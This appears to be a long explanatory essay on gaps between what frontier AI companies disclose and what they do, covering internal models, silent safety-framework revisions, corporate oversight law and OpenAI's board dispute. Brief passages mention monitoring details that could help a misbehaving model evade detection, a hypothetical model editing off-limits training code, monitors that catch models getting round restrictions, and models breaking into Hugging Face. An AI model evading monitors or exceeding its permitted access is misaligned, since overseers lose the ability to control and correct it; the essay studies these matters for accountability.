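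Trade-secret law supports these arrangements. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily find it out, and if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. European Union law also requires reasonable steps. The owner does not have to register the secret, and protection can last as long as the secrecy does, whereas a patent requires publication and expires. However, the law does not stop a rival from working out the same method independently or learning it by taking apart a lawfully bought product.

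Reasonable measures need not be perfect. In a 1970 case, photographers had flown over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas and taken pictures that could have revealed a secret process. The plant had no roof yet, but a federal appeals court held that DuPont did not have to put up an expensive temporary cover to prevent that kind of spying. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. They listed Google's guards, cameras, entry badges and network monitoring as its precautions, and alleged that Ding had evaded them by pasting material into a notes app and saving it as PDF files.

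A company that takes no precautions risks losing its legal protection, so its lawyers have good reason to recommend many. Staff may then mark documents "confidential" whether or not the contents matter. Code names, locked files and non-disclosure agreements are poor evidence that a project is dangerous or improper, because a company would use the same measures for a new chip design or a customer list.

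### Four reasons for withholding

Competition is the most obvious reason for secrecy. Rivals can copy a training method if they learn about it, or speed up work on their own model if they hear about a new one. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as AI does more AI research, because a company with the best model may gain more by using it to build the next one than by selling it. Charnock and colleagues add that even disclosing how much computing power goes to internal work could prompt competitors to speed up.

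A company may also worry about theft. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Details of where the weights are stored, who can reach them or how the monitoring works would help a thief. Information about monitoring might also help a misbehaving model avoid detection.

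The third reason is to prevent people from misusing the information or the model, even if they obtained it honestly. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for not releasing Mythos Preview generally, since attackers as well as defenders could use the model to find weaknesses.

Companies also withhold information to avoid embarrassment. Poor safety tests, weak supervision or an unpopular customer may bring bad publicity or attention from regulators. Charnock and colleagues recognise this as an obstacle to disclosure. They also point out that companies may look less carefully for problems if they have to publish what they find.

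Outsiders can seldom tell which of these reasons applies, partly because one decision can have several. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited both competition and safety for leaving out the training details. It did not say which mattered more, but Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition did at the time. The leaked draft about Mythos said that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, whereas the April announcement emphasised the danger of misuse. Both explanations may be true, though concern about misuse sounds more responsible.

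A company also has little reason to volunteer the least flattering explanation. Outsiders learned that publicity was one motive for Google's silence about Maven only because somebody leaked emails. In them, Fei-Fei Li, then Google Cloud's chief scientist for AI, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they talked about the contract, and warned that it would be "red meat to the media". Executives' public statements do not always explain the secrecy either. When Hoffman asked Bezos whether Prometheus's data was proprietary, Bezos replied that the work was so difficult that protecting it from competitors was the least of his worries. The company still would not name its manufacturing partners. They may have asked for privacy, or Prometheus may care more about competitors than Bezos suggested.

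Outsiders cannot directly test a company's stated reason for secrecy, because they cannot see whether the withheld material would help a rival, a thief or an attacker. They can partly test it by seeing whether the company accepts an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues propose, in which developers give the public a summary and share the sensitive details privately with regulators or trusted evaluators. This should meet most concerns about competition and misuse, but a company with something embarrassing to hide would still have reason to refuse. A refusal is therefore some evidence of embarrassment, though fairly weak, because the company may doubt that the recipient can keep the material safe.

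### A public model with fewer safeguards

Some projects do not fit neatly into the four kinds. For example, a company might sell a model to the public and let its staff use a version that refuses far fewer requests. There can be good reasons for this. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, because refusals would have hidden what it could do.

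Whether the staff version counts as an unreleased model depends on how the company made it. If engineers only switched off a separate filter that blocks certain answers, the staff version uses the same trained model as the public one, so it is not unreleased. If they trained the model differently so that it would refuse less, the result is a separate model that the public cannot use, so it is unreleased even if it has the same name. Names are an unreliable guide, since Anthropic (2026) described Claude Fable 5, which is available for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Outsiders usually cannot see which change a company has made, and the staff may be able to do much the same things in either case.

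This is a weakness in the category of unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues largely avoid it because their definition of internal deployment includes models that the public can also use. They use "unreleased" only for a separate problem, which is that outsiders find it especially hard to judge the abilities of a model they cannot try. That problem is milder here because outsiders can learn a lot from the public version, although they will probably underestimate the staff version's abilities on the subjects where the safeguards matter, such as hacking.

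The project is easier to classify by its purpose. If the company has disclosed that the less restricted version exists but not that staff use it to write training code, it has hidden a purpose. If it has also disclosed that use, the project is not confidential in the relevant sense, no matter how few safeguards the model has.

The invented project run by the chief of disruption belongs in two of the four categories. The model is unreleased, and the website's phrase "explores new products" does not reveal that the model writes training code for its successor. If the team has found a new way of getting a model to do this, the project also involves an undisclosed method. The team is not unannounced, because the website mentions it. If the company replaced the model with its public one, with the filters switched off, it could truthfully say that the team uses no unreleased model, which might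 reassure an outsider. The public would still not know that the model was writing its successor's training code.

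## The gap between what companies say and what they do

A disclosure gap is the difference between what a company has told outsiders and what it is doing. At an AI company, the gap covers which projects exist, how capable the systems are, how the company uses them, and which rules it applies to them.

Measuring the gap requires evidence of both what companies say and what they do. This is fairly easy to get for rules, because companies publish them and usually announce changes. It is harder for capability, where an outsider needs the company's internal test results, and nearly impossible for projects, because nobody can count projects they have never heard of. The evidence is therefore best on rules and worst on projects, but the gap in rules is not necessarily the largest.

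### Which projects exist

To hire people, a company has to describe the work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examines the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. Denain and Hutcheson wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

OpenAI had 15 open jobs related to a consumer device. One advertisement described camera systems for a portable, battery-powered product, another was for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. Two jobs in Singapore suggested that manufacturing was getting closer. OpenAI was also advertising seven robotics jobs, two for early-stage social products and 21 for chip development, which made up about 3% of all its openings. Google DeepMind's nine robotics jobs suggested work on a humanoid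 robot with dexterous hands.

These are good clues, but they do not measure a gap, because Denain and Hutcheson did not check which projects the companies had already announced. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI bought a hardware start-up co-founded by the designer Jony Ive and said it was working on devices. Its job advertisements added details to a project the public already knew about. Advertisements also show only whom a company hopes to hire. Twenty openings could belong to a large team or to one that does not exist yet, and the company may never fill them.

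Job advertisements reveal the most when a company needs skills it lacks. OpenAI had to look for camera engineers, but a developer that wants an unreleased model to write training code can reassign its existing researchers. Research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open jobs and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work was the largest category at both, at 31% and 28%. Readers can therefore learn the most from a careers page about new products, which the company must eventually announce to sell, and the least about internal research. The invented project's 40 employees might have joined it without answering an advertisement, or might have answered one for a "research engineer".

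Hidden customers are also difficult to find through job advertisements. Anthropic and OpenAI each advertised ten jobs selling to government, including two at Anthropic and one at OpenAI specifically for national security. These show that both companies wanted such customers, but not which agencies were buying or why, which is what Google's employees wanted to know about Project Maven. A lack of advertisements is even weaker evidence, as Google DeepMind's advertisements contain little about selling because Google's existing sales staff do that work.

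### How capable the systems are

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and saw data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

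METR compared models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. An index like this is useful because individual tests wear out. Once every good model scores close to 100%, a test can no longer tell them apart. The index combines many tests into one number by estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each test is at the same time. Its basic formula is:

predicted score = σ(a × (C − D))

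Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The predicted score is 50% when a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, and it rises as the model improves. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. The fitted values allow comparisons between two models that have no tests in common, as long as enough other models' scores connect the tests.

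According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly Anthropic's own. The public and internal data overlap very little, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

METR plotted Anthropic's public and internal models on one chart, dating each internal model from the day most employees could use it. Brinton used the chart in *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, to calculate the daily gap between the best internal and public models from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable.

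Epoch AI found that the best score on its own public index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points would be a little over four months of progress. According to Anthropic's figures from spring 2026, its version of the index rose by 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards. At the higher rate, five points is about two months. If those rates are roughly right for METR's chart, Anthropic's staff were on average two to four months ahead of the public.

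That is less than the six months for which OpenAI had GPT-4 to itself, but a shorter wait can still leave a larger gap if models are improving faster. A company that always releases its models three months late would be about 4 points ahead of the public at Anthropic's old rate of progress and about 7 points ahead at the new one. Outsiders would know less about what its best systems could do, even though its release policy hadn't changed.

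The five-point figure is only a rough guide. It comes from one person's reading of a chart and covers one company for seven months. The period begins when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, an unusually large improvement, so the average is probably higher than it would have been a year earlier. The figure also depends on who counts as the public, since selected companies had access to Mythos Preview from April. No comparable figure seems to exist for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

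Leaving out internal models also affects estimates of how quickly a company is improving. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times the rate before October 2025. According to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and which finished training between July and October.

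The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The extra models may matter more for the shape of the trend. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR itself cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

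METR also compared Anthropic's public August 2026 report on the risks of its models with a fuller version that the company gave it privately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much development was speeding up. This is stronger evidence of a gap than the chart, because METR had read both Anthropic's public and private accounts of the same period.

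### How companies use their systems

Much less is known about how companies use AI internally. The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers grade AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed many of the questions and added companies, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that disclosure about what happens after a model's release was among the weakest areas in 2025. That finding mainly concerns products that customers already use. A developer could score well by publishing statistics about its customers without disclosing which models write its training code.

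A pilot exercise by METR comes closer to examining this gap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The exercise shows that large developers have such information and can share it with an outside organization. It does not measure the gap, because the companies took part voluntarily and METR was studying the risk from misbehaving AI agents, not checking the companies' public statements.

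In METR's later work at Anthropic, employees said that AI speeds up research there mostly by assisting people and not yet by working on its own, though METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more. An outsider judging the invented project would want the same kind of information about a particular team, because "assisting people" could mean that a researcher checks every line of code the model writes or approves a thousand lines after a glance.

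Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reported that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said of AI companies' internal systems that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan and Manning are well placed to hear about such things, but their testimony doesn't include a count of how many systems lacked safeguards. A missing safeguard also matters much more for a model that can start training runs than for one that summarises meetings.

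To measure the gap properly for models in use, a researcher would need to compare a company's public description of a model's work with its own records of what the model did and how closely people checked it. No such study seems to have been published, so the size of this gap is unknown. It may be the gap that matters most when a model is building its successor.

### Which rules apply

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies revise these documents as they learn more, and a reader who remembers last year's version may not realise that a promise has been removed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how often companies' explanations of their revisions identify what changed.

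Zhu collected every available version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven developers had made revisions that could be compared. Zhu broke the documents into individual commitments and traced 710 of them across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, who had to act, what triggered it or how binding it was.

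Zhu classified each change by what someone would learn from reading only the company's account of the revision. A change was "announced" if that reader would know that a commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. It was "silent" if the account gave no indication of the change.

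Companies had published some account of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. In those accounts, companies did not fully announce 252 of the changes (64%). The 252 include 118 silent changes, which make up 30% of the 392.

| Revision | Material changes | Not fully announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
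| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation of any of them. They do not affect the percentages, so a company can avoid this measure by explaining nothing. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, the most helpful practice Zhu found. It did not do so for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Its explanation of that revision omitted changes including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

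Some of the changes are easy to miss even in a careful reading of the announcement. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered AI that substantially sped up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the number and compared progress with "historical rates", while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI's first framework committed it to continue enabling outside research and government access. The second kept only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and the twelve items in its changelog did not include this change.

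Zhu also found that, across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Where companies had published an account of their changes, they did not fully announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions. A company may have a good reason to weaken a commitment, such as dropping a test that did not work, but readers can judge the reason only if they notice the change.

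Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is that specialists write the changelog and miss changes outside their own work. That would explain why accounts are patchy, but not why they are patchier about weakenings. The other is decoupling, as described by Meyer and Rowan. A company practising it would probably advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu thinks the greater silence about weakenings fits decoupling better, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, because the people who write a changelog may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

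The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the checking, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic's results are not flattering, although using its own models might seem to favour it. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partially announced, which affects the 64% figure. They agreed 94% of the time on whether the account pointed to the change at all, which determines the 30% figure. But that figure was higher before Zhu rechecked the disputed cases and moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced.

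The figures also depend on the unit of counting, and fall to 49% and 20% if Zhu counts changed sections instead of individual commitments. The study doesn't compare AI companies with other industries, so nobody knows whether banks or drug companies would do better. It supports the fairly modest conclusion that someone who relies on a developer's own account of a revision will miss a good deal, and is more likely to miss a loosened promise than a tightened one.

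Even unchanged rules are of limited use if readers cannot tell which system they cover. A company can change a product without renaming it, by retraining the model, adjusting a filter or rewriting the model's hidden instructions. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a "silent update" if it materially affects what users get and the company does not disclose it. In August 2026 they published a scorecard with 29 questions about nine companies that sell access to their own models, and further questions about seven services that host models for others.

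The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Seven published numerical results of safety tests, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model the company had tested. Only two companies clearly marked safety-related changes in their release notes. None of the seven companies to which the question applied disclosed the exact model version behind its chatbot.

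OpenAI's report on GPT-5 is about 40 pages long and gives detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Software developers can request a dated version from August 2025, but the report does not say which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months. It recorded the releases in its public notes, but customers could not tell from the name alone that the model had changed.

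Companies could keep better records. Replicate, a hosting service, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that nothing has changed. Outsiders can also test a product repeatedly for changes in its behaviour, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict such testing or restrict competitive use broadly enough to discourage it.

The scorecard measures what companies disclose, not how often they change their models without saying so. A company with a poor score might never have made an unannounced change. One person did the scoring, and a second checked the evidence. The study covers only systems that outsiders can use, which have a name, a price list and usually a safety report. The invented project's model has none of these, so an outsider could not match it to a set of rules.

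### When companies claim too much

Companies also sometimes claim to have AI that they do not have. The SEC brought one of its first cases of this kind against Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto that served American clients. From 2019 to 2023, Delphia said in regulatory filings, in a press release and on its website that it used AI to choose investments based on client data such as spending and social media activity.

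SEC examiners asked about the claims in 2021, and Delphia admitted that it had neither used its clients' data in this way nor created an algorithm to do so. But it kept making similar claims in its marketing. In March 2024 it settled with the SEC for $225,000, without admitting or denying the findings, and accepted a formal censure and an order not to break the same rules again.

Delphia was a small financial company, so its case is weak evidence of how often frontier developers exaggerate. It does show a motive, since clients were more likely to invest if they believed the adviser had an advantage over others. A frontier developer's rapid progress towards AI that improves itself may attract investors, but it can also alarm regulators and encourage rivals to hurry. The developer could therefore be tempted to emphasise its progress to investors and play it down to regulators and rivals.

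People can also exaggerate sincerely. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and thought the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be honest, since the employees had answered quickly and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for chips or a colleague's decision. If Anthropic had advertised the figure of 12 without that explanation, it would have been very misleading without inventing anything.

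### Why a gap need not be a lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Most of the gaps described above are not lies by this definition, and what an outsider can fairly complain about varies from gap to gap.

Sometimes a company says nothing about a subject. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 30 days before the public heard of it, and the company did not deny the model's existence during that time. US securities law usually treats silence more leniently than a misleading statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under a central part of the main anti-fraud rule, but can sue over a half-truth. The court compared a child who does not tell their parents they ate a whole cake with one who says they had dessert. Silence can still be wrong if the company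 had a duty to speak or if people needed a warning.

In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If Brinsa's account is right, the public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so calling it a lie would be unfair. But it sounded more certain than the company was, and a reader would probably have imagined a figure well short of two.

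An outdated statement was true when the company made it. Anthropic's February risk report was outdated by March, when staff were already using Mythos Preview. Every report goes out of date, so it is fair to judge a company by how long it leaves a report uncorrected and whether it knows that people still rely on it. Dating a statement helps because readers then know to check what has happened since.

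A false statement conflicts with the facts at the time, but it may be a mistake. Integral's finance chief, for example, sent an email that wrongly listed Gary Prince as a company officer. Delphia's claims are harder to excuse because it repeated them after admitting to examiners that the system did not exist. Whether a false statement was a mistake can also matter legally, because California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

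The invented company says on its website that the chief of disruption's team "explores new products". On the facts given, this description is vague. The team is helping to build a new model, which is a kind of product if the company plans to sell it. The website doesn't mention that an unreleased model is writing the training code, and readers wouldn't guess it from the description.

A few more facts would change the classification. If the page describes work that the team has since stopped, the sentence is outdated. If the company has always intended to keep the successor for its own use, and the team has never worked on anything for customers, the sentence is false. It would be a lie only if whoever approved the wording knew it was false and wanted readers to believe it, and an outsider would probably need an internal email or a witness to show that.

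## Who inside the company must know

An internal email or a witness can settle such a question only if somebody inside the company knew the facts. In a large company, the people who see what a model did rarely have the power to stop the project, so the information has to reach more senior people who do.

In the invented project, a researcher might notice that the model has edited an off-limits part of the training code. The researcher tells the team leader, who tells the chief of disruption. Safety reviewers learn about it from the team or their own monitoring. The chief executive hears from the chief of disruption or the reviewers, and the board hears from the chief executive or one of its own committees.

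The news can stop with any of these people, often for ordinary reasons. The researcher may reverse the edit without telling anyone. The team leader, already behind schedule, may assume it was a glitch, and the chief of disruption may think it is too technical to mention. The reviewers may have no access to the project, because need-to-know rules can exclude the specialists who would recognise the problem, as reportedly happened to Google's privacy staff with Dragonfly. Reports also lose detail as they move up the company, so a page about what the model did may reach the board as one line on a slide about good progress.

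Automatic monitoring makes the first step depend less on one researcher's judgement, but somebody still has to decide who receives the alerts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for hours or days. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting round a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user, who understands the task best but also wants it finished, can then review the work and let the model continue.

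OpenAI began sending security alerts to more people after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), alerts about likely violations of the most important security boundaries now go to safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Whether the chief executive or the directors are also told is a separate question, which the law partly addresses.

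### The duty of oversight

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines what their directors and officers owe them. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that directors had to respond if they learned of wrongdoing, but did not have to install a "corporate system of espionage" to look for it if they had no cause for suspicion.

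In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about company law, took a stricter view in a case about the health-care company Caremark. It said directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them timely and accurate information. This is the core of the duty of oversight, which directors breach if they make no real attempt to create such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore red flags, meaning signs of wrongdoing or serious harm to the company. The person suing has to prove bad faith, not just carelessness, which makes these cases very hard to win.

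In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a shareholder of Blue Bell sued after the company's ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder alleged that managers had received test results showing contamination, but that the board had no system for overseeing food safety, such as a committee or regular procedure, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the results. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, largely because food safety is essential to a company that makes only ice cream. A similar argument could apply to a frontier developer's control over its models, although no court appears to have ruled on it.

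Those decisions were about directors. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), a Court of Chancery decision, extended the duty to officers. The claim was against David Fairhurst, who had run human resources at McDonald's as its "global chief people officer". Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including two rounds of complaints to a federal agency and a strike in ten cities, and that he had harassed staff himself. More than 30 employees saw him pull a colleague onto his lap at a party in November 2018.

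Several of them reported it, and the compliance department found that Fairhurst had broken company standards. The matter then went to a board committee. The chief executive, a close friend of Fairhurst's, recommended taking away half of Fairhurst's bonus for the year, despite a zero-tolerance policy. The committee agreed. McDonald's dismissed Fairhurst a year later. The information had reached the directors, but with a recommendation from someone who had a personal reason to be lenient.

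Fairhurst argued that only directors owed a duty of oversight. Laster disagreed, partly because a board that meets six to ten times a year depends on officers for nearly everything it knows. If officers had no duty to gather information and pass it on, the board could not do its job. The chief executive's duty covers the whole company. Other officers have to set up reporting systems, and respond to red flags or report them upward, within their own areas. In serious cases, their duty extends beyond those areas, and an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot, as Laster put it, dismiss it as "not in my area".

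An earlier case that Laster relied on is closer to an AI developer's situation. The director of safety at the airline Tower Air allegedly told officers about aircraft maintenance problems, and they did nothing. A federal appeals court let the claim against the officers proceed because lives were at stake and it could see no explanation for their inaction except bad faith. The court was less sure whether they had also done wrong by failing to tell the directors.

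Directors may generally rely in good faith on what officers report. If an officer hides a problem and the board has no reason to suspect it, the officer may be liable while the directors are not. This is fair to misled directors, but it gives boards little legal incentive to ask awkward questions about a project that sounds healthy.

The McDonald's decision established only that the claim could continue, and the court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, reports that the court dismissed the remaining claims, including those against the directors, on March 1, 2023. The claim against Fairhurst failed for a procedural reason, according to another law firm, Duane Morris. A claim for breach of this duty belongs to the company, so shareholders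 must normally ask the board to bring it or show that asking would be futile.

In practice, the board is the main enforcer of an officer's duty, and it can act only if it finds out about the breach. The duty protects the company and its shareholders, so harm that a model does to outsiders matters under this law mostly because it may involve law-breaking or cost the company a lot of money.

### When the title leaves the area undefined

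Harassment complaints were clearly part of a chief people officer's job, but a chief of disruption's responsibilities are much less obvious. Delaware's courts do not seem to have decided how the duty applies to an officer with no defined area, so the rest of this discussion is inference from the McDonald's decision.

A court would probably look at the executive's actual work, as the court in Washington did when deciding whether Gary Prince was an officer. If the chief of disruption runs the team whose model writes training code, the executive's area includes that model's behaviour, whatever the title suggests. The executive would have to make an honest effort to learn what the model was doing and would have to deal with serious warnings or pass them on.

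A vague remit probably does little to reduce an officer's duty, but it makes a breach much harder to prove where two officers' roles meet. Suppose the model's code introduces a flaw into its successor. The chief of disruption may think that checking the successor is a job for the head of research, who may assume that the team checked its own code. If both are sincere, a shareholder would struggle to prove that either acted in bad faith.

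This excuse is weaker for the chief executive, whose duty covers the whole company, including work that falls between two executives' roles. A chief executive who creates a post without saying what it covers, and then hears that nobody is checking the successor's code, has received a red flag.

A title's wording may matter more in determining where a shareholder can sue. A Delaware statute lets the state's courts hear claims against a company's officers even if they live elsewhere. It lists some posts by name, such as president, chief financial officer and chief legal officer. It also covers the highly paid executives whom a company names in its securities filings, and anyone who has agreed in writing to be covered. A chief of disruption is not on the list and would be covered only through pay or agreement. The company could avoid most of these problems by writing down which responsibilities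 the executive has and who has the others.

### What OpenAI's directors said they had not been told

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. It said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. At the time, the directors who had voted for the removal gave the public, the staff and the investors almost nothing with which to judge that complaint. Most employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

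Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The last complaint is the most serious for a board that oversees safety, because directors cannot tell whether a process works if they have been misinformed about it.

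Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. In another case, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the panel approved it. Altman did not mention the test during an hours-long meeting with directors, and one of them learned about it just afterwards from an employee in a corridor.

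Some of the information reached the directors without going through the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, then both chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the problem disappear. He also acknowledged that much of what he had believed was second-hand. Reporting privately to the board can prevent a manager from blocking bad news, but it also means that the person best placed to correct a mistake does not see the report.

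Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, rejected Toner's account in The Economist. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", and that ChatGPT had been a research project built on an already available model. That is a reasonable argument that the launch did not look important enough to bring to the board, but it does not address the complaint about the safety panel. OpenAI said that Altman had no financial interest in the fund.

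The new board relied heavily on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors were entitled to remove Altman, but that his conduct did not require it, and that they had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

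This conflicts with Toner's account less than it first appears to. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what they were not told, without believing that any product is dangerous. The summary did not address their examples individually, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders still cannot tell which version of each event is right.

### How OpenAI's board has changed

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors. Two months later, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. In September, the company made it an independent board committee without him. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Its chair is Zico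 Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and the committee became part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the terms it agreed with them, the committee can require safety measures and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

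These changes give the directors more power than the old board's safety arrangements did, but they deal less directly with the old board's complaint about the information it received. The committee still gets most of its information from the company's staff. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Under that wording, someone in the company chooses which decisions the group sees. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a nonprofit concerned with AI risk grades the leading developers, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group. It also recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

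### Rules for models that only staff use

Safety frameworks developed mainly to decide whether a model was safe to release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they typically include conditions for halting development, arrangements for oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. A company that plans to keep a model to itself never has to decide whether to release it, so it needs a rule that applies earlier, when staff want to start using the model.

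Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a check of this kind. A day is enough to run many automated tests and find obvious misbehaviour, but not to learn how a model behaves on a week-long job. It also may not show what happens when hundreds of employees give the model work that nobody thought to test.

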